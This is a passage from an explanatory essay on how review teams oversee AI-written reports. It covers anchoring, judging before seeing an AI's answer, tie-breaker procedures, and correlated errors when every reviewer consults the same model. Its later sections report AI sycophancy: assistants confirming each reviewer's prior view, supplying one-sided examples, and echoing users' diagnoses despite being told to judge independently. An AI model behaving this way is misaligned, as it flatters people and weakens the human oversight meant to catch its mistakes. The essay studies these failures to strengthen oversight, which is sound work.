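Even with these limits, the cases share a weakness that a review team could address. An organisation can make it easy to dissent without making anyone responsible for dealing with the dissent. The Israeli unit could write to every senior decision-maker, but if none of them had to respond, each could assume that somebody else would. The first version of the State Department's rules had the same weakness.

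A right to a reply helps, but it doesn't guarantee serious consideration. The State Department can meet its deadline for replying by thanking the author and restating its policy. At the NRC, the head of the office that took the disputed position normally decides whether the objection is right, although an independent panel's report makes it harder to dismiss a good objection without explanation.

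For the job-training report, the council could require a named person to answer every written objection before it votes. Suppose the programme's manager objects to the exclusion rule because of how staff keep the records. The objection may achieve nothing if the person can simply reply, "we followed standard practice". The reply should have to state how many people the rule removed and how the result changes when they are included. Even if the person answering still wanted to keep the rule, the council would see the corrected average beside the report's.

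Even a duty to reply doesn't help if all three reviewers have accepted the AI assistant's answer about the rule and nobody objects.

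## Should reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's?

Reviewers can't object to a mistake they have already accepted, so an organisation could ask them to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, as a blind second checker does before learning a colleague's conclusion. Some experiments suggest this helps people notice when an AI is wrong. It doesn't reliably make their decisions more accurate overall, because people who see a usually correct AI's answer early often do well by following it.

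In most of these experiments, an AI advised people on narrow questions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Reviewing an AI-written report is harder, because the AI's answer is what the reviewer has to judge, so they must read it eventually.

### How an early answer anchors people

Anchoring is the tendency to end up close to the first answer one sees, and it affects experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' assessments with and without AI advice. When they had advice, the experts gave their original assessment only slightly more weight than the AI's. They moved towards the AI's assessment whether this made them more or less accurate, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

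People also rely more on advice that comes early. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, participants watched contestants on the TV show *Golden Balls* talk to each other, then predicted whether they would cooperate. The researchers flagged some videos with an algorithm's prediction. Participants relied significantly more on flags they saw before a video than on flags they saw after it. The algorithm was much better at the task than the participants, so in this case the early advice was probably worth following.

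An early answer may also change how carefully people study the evidence. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, asked physicians to think aloud while they diagnosed cases. Some received an AI's advice along with the clinical information, some received it after making their own diagnosis, and some had no advice. Physicians without advice did worst, and those who diagnosed first did best. They studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, so committing to an answer didn't stop them from changing it.

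### Trials of judging first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. Doctors and pilots used such steps, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", long before anyone applied them to AI. An influential 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested them on people receiving AI advice. According to the summary of this work in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance less reliably than withholding information or making people commit to a judgement before they saw the AI's. But people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

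Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh and colleagues ran one of the more relevant experiments for review teams, because it tested forcing steps on longer AI work. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before reading each draft closely, one group identified assumptions behind the plan, a second considered what would happen if one of the plan's steps changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from participants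 who did no exercise. Participants thought considering changes was more helpful, even though the people who did it had the highest rate of over-reliance.

They had all seen the AI's plan before they did the exercises, so the experiment tested the effect of thinking harder about an AI's proposal, not of forming a view without it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared the two orders by giving 70 American physicians up to six cases taken from real patients. One group could use a specially adapted version of GPT-4 from the start. The other group diagnosed each case with ordinary reference sources, then received the AI's opinion and a comparison of the two. The second group averaged 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. The first group averaged 85%, which isn't significantly different from the second group's final score.

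On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who made their own judgement first. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group did with its help, so physicians risked little by following it. Making their own judgement first might have worked better if the AI had been wrong more often.

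Experts marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings undercounted them less when they used AI as a later quality check than when they used it from the start. The difference was about 24 percentage points in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025). Many of the experts still preferred to have the AI from the start because they found this more efficient and felt more confident. If an organisation lets reviewers choose, most may look at the AI's judgement before forming their own.

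There is less evidence that judging first teaches people to judge well without the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims. Some saw an AI's answer first and others started with the evidence. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without an AI, and those who had started with the evidence did no better. The AI's answers in the practice session were always correct, so the study can't show which order protects people from a wrong answer.

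Committing to a judgement first probably protects reviewers more when they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which people's first answers to visual puzzles differed from an AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 36% of the time when they were most confident. This exploratory analysis covered only 27 people, but it suggests that a finance officer who writes down a hesitant guess about a statistical method will probably drop it after reading a different one from the AI. A team can limit the damage by keeping the original answers, so that colleagues can still see a doubt after the reviewer who had it has dropped it.

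### A person, an AI and a tie-breaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure they call a "hybrid confirmation tree". A person and an AI judge the same case separately, and the person gets no advice from the AI. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and that person's answer decides it.

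They compared the tie-break procedure with the AI-as-advisor workflow using 10 existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks each had two possible answers and included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The tie-break procedure was more accurate in every dataset, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points across all of them.

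The tie-break procedure also did well against AI advice that came with an explanation. It did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time there, so the tie-breakers were little better than chance.

The average doesn't show the result that matters most to anyone relying on people to catch an AI's mistakes. Although the tie-break procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than AI-as-advisor when the AI was right, it was 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. In those cases, it was also 17.2 points less accurate than people working without any AI.

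The difference comes from what happened after the first person and the AI disagreed:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Right in the end with a tie-breaker | Right in the end with AI-as-advisor |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 71% | 34% |
| The AI was wrong | 47% | 80% |

In every 100 cases, people disagreed with the AI about 21 times when it was right and about 13 times when it was wrong. Tie-breakers reached the right answer in about 15 of the 21, compared with about seven for people with an AI adviser. In the other 13, tie-breakers were right about six times and people with an adviser about ten times. The tie-break procedure therefore gained eight right answers and lost four. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, which gave the procedure many more chances to gain than to lose.

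### Why tie-breakers caught fewer AI mistakes

On a question with two answers, anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI must be right. Under AI-as-advisor, that person only has to stand firm. A tie-breaker has to work out the answer from the beginning, on a case that has already fooled the AI and may be difficult for people too. The formulas that Berger and colleagues use for the two workflows reduce to a simple comparison:

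share of AI mistakes caught with a tie-breaker = h × t

share of AI mistakes caught with AI-as-advisor = h × s

Here h is the chance that the first person, working alone, gets a case right when the AI gets it wrong, t is the chance that the tie-breaker also gets it right, and s is the chance that the first person sticks to a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. The tie-break procedure catches fewer mistakes whenever t is smaller than s. In these datasets, t was 47% and s was 80%.

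Participants mostly kept their first answer. They also rejected about two-thirds of the good advice that contradicted them, so the 80% doesn't mean that they were good at recognising bad advice. Keeping a first answer leads to mistakes when the AI is usually right, but it helps when the AI is wrong. Reviewers who are tired, or who trust the AI more than these participants did, could easily have a lower s.

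Average accuracy becomes an even worse guide to oversight as AI improves. Suppose the AI were right 95% of the time and the two gaps stayed at 10.4 and 11.9 points. The tie-break procedure's overall advantage would rise to about 9 points, but it would still be 11.9 points worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and an organisation that measured only the average would miss this.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At the accuracy in these datasets, the tie-break procedure's advantage would disappear if missing an AI's mistake did about three times as much harm as wrongly overruling the AI. Nobody sorting book reviews would accept a slower or less accurate procedure to catch more of the AI's mistakes, but a council deciding whether to keep paying for a harmful programme might.

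Berger and colleagues simulated the tie-break procedure by taking answers that people had given without AI advice and calculating what every possible pair of people would have decided. A real tie-breaker might take more care, knowing that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, or might consult the same AI and so no longer give an independent judgement. The models were also mostly older or simpler than current ones, and the only chatbot among them was ChatGPT 3.5.

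The comparison also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of judging first, because in several of the datasets people in the AI-as-advisor condition had answered before they saw the AI's advice. Answering first may partly explain why they rejected wrong advice so often. The study is more useful for deciding what to do once a person and an AI have reached different answers.

A team that mainly wants to catch AI mistakes could keep the separate first judgements but investigate each disagreement instead of putting it to a vote. In 13 cases out of 100, the first person spotted the AI's mistake, but tie-breakers overruled that person about half the time. Investigating would give the team a chance to catch all 13 mistakes, though the team would also spend time on the 21 disagreements where the AI was right. It would still miss roughly ten other AI mistakes, because the first person made the same ones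 and so there was no disagreement to investigate.

The tie-break procedure also needs extra people. A second person had to step in for 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the best people for tie-breaking. When the tie-breaker was among the most accurate third of participants, the procedure beat AI-as-advisor by 17 points if the first person was in the least accurate third, and by 5.6 points if the first person was in the most accurate third. With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, it did slightly worse than AI-as-advisor.

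### When a group sees the AI's answer

Discussion made people more likely to accept a bad answer from an AI in an experiment by Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, even though only one member of a group needed to notice the problem and speak up. The 326 participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. They could all see the prediction of COMPAS, an algorithm that several American states have used for this purpose. Some participants decided alone, while others discussed each defendant in an online chat with one or two people until they agreed.

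When COMPAS was wrong, groups followed it 68% of the time and individuals 53% of the time. Groups also followed it more often when it was right, so groups and individuals were about equally accurate, at 58% and 55%.

The chat logs suggest how this happened. Every chat opened with a message giving the algorithm's prediction, and many groups began by discussing it. Others treated it as a deciding vote when they disagreed. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." But every member had seen the prediction before the discussion began and may already have moved towards it.

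In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that groups relied on AI less than individuals did. Master's students attempted 19 logic puzzles, either alone or in teams of four. A simulated chatbot gave right answers to the first nine puzzles and wrong answers to six of the remaining ten. Teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one. With the chatbot's help, teams solved at least 75% of the puzzles and individuals 69%.

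Everyone in that experiment answered each puzzle privately before seeing the chatbot's answer, whereas nobody in the COMPAS experiment recorded a view of a defendant first. This could explain the different results, but so could the difference in tasks. A student who spots an error in a logic puzzle can often prove it to the others, but nobody can prove that a defendant won't commit another crime. The students also met in person, while the people judging defendants exchanged typed messages with strangers.

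Natali and colleagues also varied when teams saw the chatbot's answer. "Group-first" teams discussed a puzzle for a minute and settled on an answer, then saw the chatbot's and had another minute to decide. "AI-first" teams saw the chatbot's answer, then discussed the puzzle for two minutes. AI-first teams finished with 79% of the puzzles right and group-first teams with 75%, a difference of less than one puzzle per team. The chatbot misled group-first teams less often, but they also rejected more of its right answers.

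Very few teams took part, so these differences may be due to chance. The paper reports six teams, but its error counts imply seven, with three AI-first and four group-first. The AI-first teams also had twice as long to discuss the chatbot's answer.

Whether reviewers should commit first also depends on how good the AI is and what the team needs to understand for itself. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* describes two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions with help from an algorithm. When teams received the advice early, they adopted it more readily and made better decisions, but they put less effort into working out together how the evidence related to the outcome. When the researchers made the algorithm less accurate, early advice made the teams perform worse.

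Reviewers of an AI-written report often don't know how good the AI is at that kind of work. They also have to work together to understand the report well enough to find a flaw in it, and early advice seems to reduce this sort of joint effort. This is a reason to let them talk before they see an assistant's opinion, although both experiments had people make predictions rather than check finished work.

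### What reviewers can do without at first

A reviewer has to read a report before judging it, but can leave much of the accompanying material until afterwards. An AI agent may deliver its work with reasons for its choices, a statement of its confidence and a list of the checks it ran. The reviewer's own assistant may add another opinion.

The agent's reasons are probably the most persuasive part of its output. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made decisions about tutoring with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They over-relied on it more often when it gave written reasons, but not when it only highlighted the relevant text. Reviewers will usually need to read the reasons, because a strange choice may have a good explanation, but they could note their own concerns first.

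Information that reviewers can check should stay visible. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on AI answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people found it easier to verify a data analysis when the AI had divided it into editable steps and assumptions. For the job-training report, reviewers would immediately see that the exclusion rule removed 80 of the 200 participants. The sentence explaining that analysts commonly drop incomplete records could come later.

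If the AI's stated confidence is hidden, reviewers may miss a useful warning. Research cited in *Is That Clear?* found that people relied less on a chatbot's answers when it expressed uncertainty. But a reviewer may stop looking for errors after reading that the AI is highly confident. Showing the AI's stated confidence after the reviewer's first reading mostly avoids both problems.

There don't seem to be any experiments on withholding an AI's assessment of its own work, such as a note that it has tested the data and found no problems. The best argument for delaying the assessment comes from hospitals, where nurses double-checking a colleague's work weren't making a separate check if they already knew what the colleague had found. The assessment could still be valuable later, particularly if it lists tests the reviewer can repeat.

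An assistant's opinion is the easiest to postpone, because the reviewer has to ask for it. What the reviewer includes in the request also matters. Everett and colleagues put the physician's answers in the same message as an instruction to analyse the case independently before considering them, but the AI apparently didn't do so. In a sample of cases where the AI had seen the physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all of them 48% of the time. When it hadn't seen any physician's answers, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

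If a reviewer writes down a judgement and then pastes it into the assistant, the assistant may therefore repeat that judgement instead of giving an independent one. Reviewers would do better to start a new conversation, give the assistant the material they reviewed and ask a neutral question.

### Predicting the exclusion rule

The three reviewers of the job-training report could use these ideas by predicting its most important choices before they open it. The council might organise the review like this:

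1. Each reviewer receives the council's question, a description of the data and the number of people who took the training, but not the report.
2. Working alone and without an assistant, each one writes down whose earnings should count towards the average and what to do about anyone who has no earnings record. They hand in their answers.
3. They read the report's methods and see how many people each rule removes. They mark every difference from what they wrote.
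4. They meet to discuss the differences. Only then do they read the AI agent's reasons and its account of its own checks, or ask an assistant.

The programme's manager might write, "No record usually means they haven't found a job, so count them as earning nothing." The statistician might write that the average should include everyone who took the training, and that someone should find out why any records are missing. The finance officer might suggest leaving incomplete records out. The report's rule matches the finance officer's suggestion and conflicts with the other two, so the team has something specific to investigate before anyone calls the rule standard practice.

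This works partly because it changes what the manager has to think about. A manager asked whether a line about data cleaning is reasonable may defer to the statistician, but can use their own knowledge to answer a question about people with no earnings record.

Writing predictions first could also make reviewers trust a mistake more. All three might write that incomplete records should be left out, since that is a common practice, and the report would then match their predictions. Whoever writes the questions also needs to know where such reports usually fail. A standard form could ask about missing data, the comparison group and anyone left out of the analysis, but reviewers can't predict every choice in a long report.

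A difference between the manager's answer and the report also shouldn't count as proof that the report is wrong. In the cases Berger and colleagues studied, the AI was right in about six out of ten disagreements with the first person. The manager's answer is useful because it gives the team a reason to ask what happened to the 80 people with no earnings record, and the team can settle whether they had jobs by checking the tax files.

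## How does each procedure fail when every reviewer consults the same model?

The plan for reviewing the job-training report required reviewers to write down their own views before opening an assistant. On many teams, every reviewer will have the same assistant open from the start, whichever procedure the team follows. If the assistant doesn't flag that the exclusion rule removes people without jobs, the team can follow its procedure perfectly and still approve the report.

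No experiments seem to have tested these procedures on teams that share a model. The failures described here are therefore inferred, though researchers have observed several of the steps leading to them in other settings.

| Procedure | What happens if the shared model misses the problem | Observed or reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | The advocate raises the model's stock objections | Stock objections observed in AI-written reviews; the rest is reasoning |
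| Private lists and pre-mortems | Several lists repeat one source | Observed in brainstorming and, less clearly, in peer review |
| Delphi | Estimates start close together, and the narrow range looks like confidence | Reasoning, though people's estimates also converge without AI |
| Discussion | The team talks about whatever the model mentioned | Observed in a puzzle experiment |
| Blind check | Both checkers get the same wrong answer | Reasoning |
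| Tie-breaker | The model in effect votes twice | Reasoning |
| Written dissent | Nobody has an objection to record | Reasoning |

### The devil's advocate's objections

Suppose the finance officer has to attack the report, is short of time, and asks the assistant for the report's main weaknesses. The assistant replies that 120 people is a small sample and that the comparison group may differ from the people who took the training. These objections are reasonable but apply to almost any study of a training programme. The statistician answers them, and the team moves on, believing someone has tested the report. Nemeth's work suggests that a staged attack like this could even leave people surer of their original view.

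AI reviewers reuse their objections. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. In the conference's own reviews, even the most common phrases appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

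A stock question can still be a good one. For example, someone should ask about the job-training report, "How does the method handle missing records?" The finance officer doesn't get that question because the assistant has treated the rule as routine. It is also only a guess that a busy advocate would use the assistant's list instead of thinking of objections independently.

Dialectical inquiry could fail in a similar way. The team needs a rival analysis, and the quickest way to get one is to ask the assistant. If the rival analysis also drops incomplete records, both sides will share that mistake and argue about something else.

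### Private lists and pre-mortems

Writing lists privately is supposed to keep a doubt from being lost when only one reviewer has it. Suppose the three reviewers do a pre-mortem, and each works alone but asks the assistant what could have made the report's main result wrong. They get much the same answer, so all three write down the small sample. When they read out their lists, the sample size looks like the obvious problem because three people have named it separately. If they then vote, as in the nominal group technique, it comes first. Nobody has mentioned the exclusion rule, although the programme's manager might have written something about the earnings records if the assistant hadn't supplied a list.

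People's ideas become more alike when they use the same chatbot. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with all the ideas from people who worked without it. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that nine participants independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". That was an extreme case, but ideas developed with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of the researchers' 45 comparisons.

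ChatGPT improved the individual ideas, so each participant had a good reason to use it. The loss showed only when the researchers compared ideas across people.

The participants used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Inventing toys also differs from finding errors, because the number of possible toys is unlimited, while a report has only so many serious flaws and good reviewers should often name the same ones. The researchers think the convergence came partly from people typing similar prompts, so a manager would probably learn more by asking the model how the report treats people with no earnings record than by asking for its weaknesses.

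### Peer reviews are becoming more alike

Academic peer review is the closest thing to a large trial of private lists, because referees normally write their reviews before they see each other's. An early analysis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), found that reviews that most resembled others of the same paper tended to have a higher estimated share of AI-written text. But two reviews can use similar language and still raise different problems.

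In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) compared the problems that reviewers raised. An AI model listed every problem in each review and matched those that appeared in more than one review of the same paper. Gusev calculated the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they shared by the number in the shorter list. If one referee raised five problems, another raised eight, and they had one in common, the overlap would be 20%.

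At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Each referee raised about as many problems as before, but three referees together found 19.0 different problems on average, down from 19.9. The third review of a paper raised 5.46 problems that the first two had not, about 11% fewer than the 6.12 a year earlier. This is a real loss, but much smaller than the collapse in the toy experiment.

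AI probably accounts for part of this. Gusev used software that detects AI-written text and found that, across the two latest conferences, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. Similar writing styles, which could make problems easier to match, seem to explain little of this difference. When Gusev had an AI rewrite old human reviews, their overlap rose by less than one point. In the years before ChatGPT, when reviewers must have written without AI, reviews with high detector scores didn't generally overlap more than others.

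Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those referees may have used AI without leaving traces in the text, or something else may have changed. The detector also flagged about 40% of human reviews that an AI had only polished, so a flag doesn't show that AI supplied the criticisms. Gusev doesn't claim that AI caused the rise. The study also counts problems whether or not they are real, and a fall in spurious ones would be welcome.

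AI reviewers also seem to share standards that differ from people's. In Baumann and colleagues' study, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis in which scores in AI-assisted reviews were about 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews of the same papers. Adding more AI-assisted reviewers wouldn't average out this small difference, because they would all share the same bias.

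*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that referees' language had become more standardised since chatbots arrived, especially among those with little confidence in their own reviews. If their judgements have converged in the same way, referees rely on AI most when they are least able to tell that it is wrong.

### Delphi and the narrow range

In the earlier Delphi example, the statistician and the finance officer put the chance that the report's main finding is right at 90%, and the manager put it at 30%. Suppose all three first consult the assistant, whose estimate is also 90%, and each answers with the midpoint between that estimate and their own. The manager's answer rises to 60% and the others stay at 90%. The coordinator then reports an average of 80% instead of 70%, and the range has narrowed from 60 points to 30 before anyone has seen a colleague's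 answer.

In the next round, the manager sees the average and raises their estimate from 60% to 75%. The council receives three estimates between 75% and 90% for a finding that is wrong. A coordinator who asks for the reasons behind unusual answers might have drawn out the manager's doubt about the earnings records, but 60% may not look unusual enough.

The manager has also counted the assistant's opinion twice, once directly and once through the group's average. This is easy to do without noticing, as in the experiments on correlation neglect.

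These numbers are invented. Lorenz and colleagues did find that estimates converged without becoming significantly more accurate, but the students in that experiment saw each other's answers and had no AI. The shared model would make the estimates converge sooner, and the coordinator would not see why.

### Have real forecasters moved towards the models?

The best field evidence on this comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and can revise their forecasts as news arrives. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) presents three studies using Metaculus. Together they give some reason to doubt that shared AI use has made expert groups less independent.

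Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of reviewers, so swapping one of these models for another would have added little independence.

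The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models shared bad judgement. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, from the forecast probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and then doesn't happen. Two forecasters who both said 70% have the same error of 0.7, although neither misjudged the chance. Any two sensible forecasters will therefore have correlated errors by this measure. Still, all three models did share a bias towards overestimating the chance of a yes.

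The second study tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. Spiro found 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, and compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first one after February 1, 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' answers. But people would have moved towards the truth anyway as they learned more, and the models' answers often lay in the same direction. Spiro separated the two with a regression:

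change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (model's forecast − earlier forecast)

Here c measures any pull towards the models beyond the general movement towards the truth. The estimate was 0.023, so the community closed about 2% of the gap between its earlier forecast and the models'. This wasn't significantly different from zero.

The study had low statistical power and could easily have missed a real effect. If forecasters had truly moved by the estimated amount, a study of this size would have had about a 23% chance of detecting it. The data are compatible with anything from forecasters moving slightly away from the models to forecasters closing 7% of the gap. Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

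Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI models, because their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model. The site combines forecasts using a kind of median, which barely changes if only a few people copy an AI. A city's finance officer reading a statistical report is in a very different position.

The timing is an even bigger problem, because ChatGPT was only two months old when the later period began. Spiro collected the models' answers in 2025, from models that weren't available in early 2023. The study therefore shows only that ChatGPT had no detectable early effect on a group of experts, not what happens to ordinary reviewers who use the much stronger models of late 2026.

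In the third study, Spiro checked whether people had begun to make mistakes on the same topics as the models. Before ChatGPT's launch, human bias across five topics already correlated with the models' bias at 0.87. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28. With only five topics and 60 questions from after the launch, that change could easily be due to chance.

Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. This is speculative, but if true it would be bad for review teams, because the models would be most likely to miss the mistakes that people also miss. For example, many analysts drop incomplete records without asking why they are incomplete, and an assistant trained on their reports may do the same.

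### What the team talks about

The reviewers might still discover the problem when they meet, because the manager and the statistician each know half of it. But an assistant can influence the discussion by drawing attention to something else, even if it convinces no one that the exclusion rule is sound.

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports on 20 teams of three or four people who spent 40 minutes on a puzzle over a video call. At fixed intervals, a voice introduced as an AI assistant gave them a message. Teams talked more about an object just after the assistant mentioned it than at other times. They generally didn't trust the assistant, and 77% of participants didn't consider it a member of the team.

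People can be expected to discuss a hint they have just heard, and half of the teams received useful ones. The assistant's messages were also all prerecorded, so the teams couldn't question it. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects. But most people know when they are following an instruction sheet, while they may not notice that an assistant has set their agenda.

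This could make hidden profiles harder to solve. Groups already spend most of their time discussing facts everyone knows. Once all three reviewers have read the assistant's comments on the sample size, those comments become shared knowledge too, while still only the manager knows how staff keep the records. This last step is an inference, since the puzzle experiment didn't give members different facts.

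Closing the assistant before the meeting may not remove its influence completely. In another experiment by Riedl and colleagues, 97 people answered customer complaints with help from one of two versions of ChatGPT, one warm and one formal. They then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer. Each time they spoke, they used an average of 3.00 words that their own version had used, compared with 2.79 that the other version had used with someone else. The difference is small and concerns words rather than opinions.

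### Blind checkers and tie-breakers

A blind check hides the first checker's conclusion from the second, but both can still see the model's. If the statistician and the finance officer both approve the report on the assistant's advice, the council will record two independent approvals. Unlike the hospital nurses in Sydney, who knew when a colleague had told them the dose, these reviewers would have no way of knowing that they had shared a source.

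The tie-break procedure that Berger and colleagues studied amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, so a tie-breaker who consults the same AI gives that AI something close to a second vote.

In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right in 21 disagreements per 100 cases and wrong in 13. Tie-breakers working without AI were right in about 15 of the 21 and six of the 13. If they had instead adopted the AI's answer at random half the time, they would have been right in about 18 of the 21 and three of the 13. The procedure's overall accuracy would have stayed the same, but it would have caught only half as many of the AI's mistakes.

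Writing down a judgement first fails if the reviewer uses the assistant to write it. If the reviewer asked what to do about missing earnings records, the assistant would recommend dropping them, and the reviewer's judgement would then match the report. The right to record a written objection doesn't help either, because all three reviewers now believe that dropping the records is fine.

### When the model agrees with everyone

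The problems described so far arise when the assistant gives every reviewer the same answer. A different problem arises if it tells each reviewer what they already think, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Suppose the manager asks, "This rule leaves out people who never found work, doesn't it?" The assistant agrees and calls it a serious flaw. The statistician asks, "Dropping incomplete records is standard practice, isn't it?" The assistant agrees again. The two reviewers arrive at the meeting with opposite views, and each believes an impartial expert supports them.

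This is better than unanimous approval because the team can still investigate the manager's objection. But the assistant's support doesn't help the team judge who is right. Confirmation is informative only if a model confirms right views more often than wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time, and the assistant confirms 95% of the reviewer's right views and 80% of the wrong ones. After hearing "yes", the reviewer should be about 73% sure, barely more than before. If the assistant confirmed only 10% of the wrong views, the reviewer should be 96% sure after hearing "yes".

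Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured how often chatbots support both sides of a conflict. They used 1,000 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each conflict came in two versions, one told from each side, and the chatbot judged whether the person asking was at fault. In the consumer apps, Gemini 3 Flash found neither side at fault in about 21% of conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 43% and ChatGPT-5.3 in 45%.

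When Klem and Peters used the interfaces that companies provide for software developers, ChatGPT's rate fell to about 20% and DeepSeek's rose to 82%. An organisation that tests a model through one interface but gives its reviewers another could therefore badly misjudge how agreeable the model is.

However, the chatbots were judging family quarrels, where sometimes neither side has behaved badly, and they had to give a verdict without explaining it. They might be less accommodating about a question with a definite answer, such as one about a statistical report.

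### Why confirmation can teach people nothing

An experiment by Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, comes closer to the reviewers' problem, because participants had to discover a real rule. They gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked what rule had produced them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated their best guess and how sure they were, and an AI showed them more examples that followed the rule.

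If someone guesses that the numbers go up by two, the example 8, 10, 12 can't show whether the guess is right, because it fits both the guess and the real rule. The example 2, 8, 14 shows that the guess is wrong, because it fits only the real rule. Among participants who received random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with only 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with its default behavior. Confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale in the GPT-5.1 group and fell by 57 points in the group with random examples.

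Batista and Griffiths explain this with a short proof. Suppose an AI chooses its examples as if the user's guess were true, and the user treats them as fresh evidence. Then:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any possible rule, d₀ is what the user knew before, and d₁ is the AI's example. The left side is how strongly people believe in a rule after seeing the example, averaged over the different guesses they might have made and the examples they might receive. The right side is how strongly they believed in it before. So people as a group get no closer to the truth, even if they all reason perfectly from what they see, but each person who keeps asking becomes more certain of their own guess. Members of a review team could likewise disagree as much as before but all be more confident.

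An assistant can do this without saying anything false. If the finance officer asks for examples of respectable studies that dropped incomplete records, the assistant can probably supply plenty. The examples would be genuine, but they wouldn't show whether the people missing from this programme's data had jobs.

The number task took about five minutes and nothing important depended on it, so people might be more careful in a real review. But in two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that agreeable AI responses about personal conflicts made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than less agreeable responses did. A manager and a statistician in that frame of mind may be less willing to settle a disagreement and find it harder to combine what they know.

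### Agreeable advice can still be useful

The largest experiment on this question suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing an investment or updating a probability. Participants stated their initial leaning, and some then discussed the task with an AI before deciding. The AI was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it.

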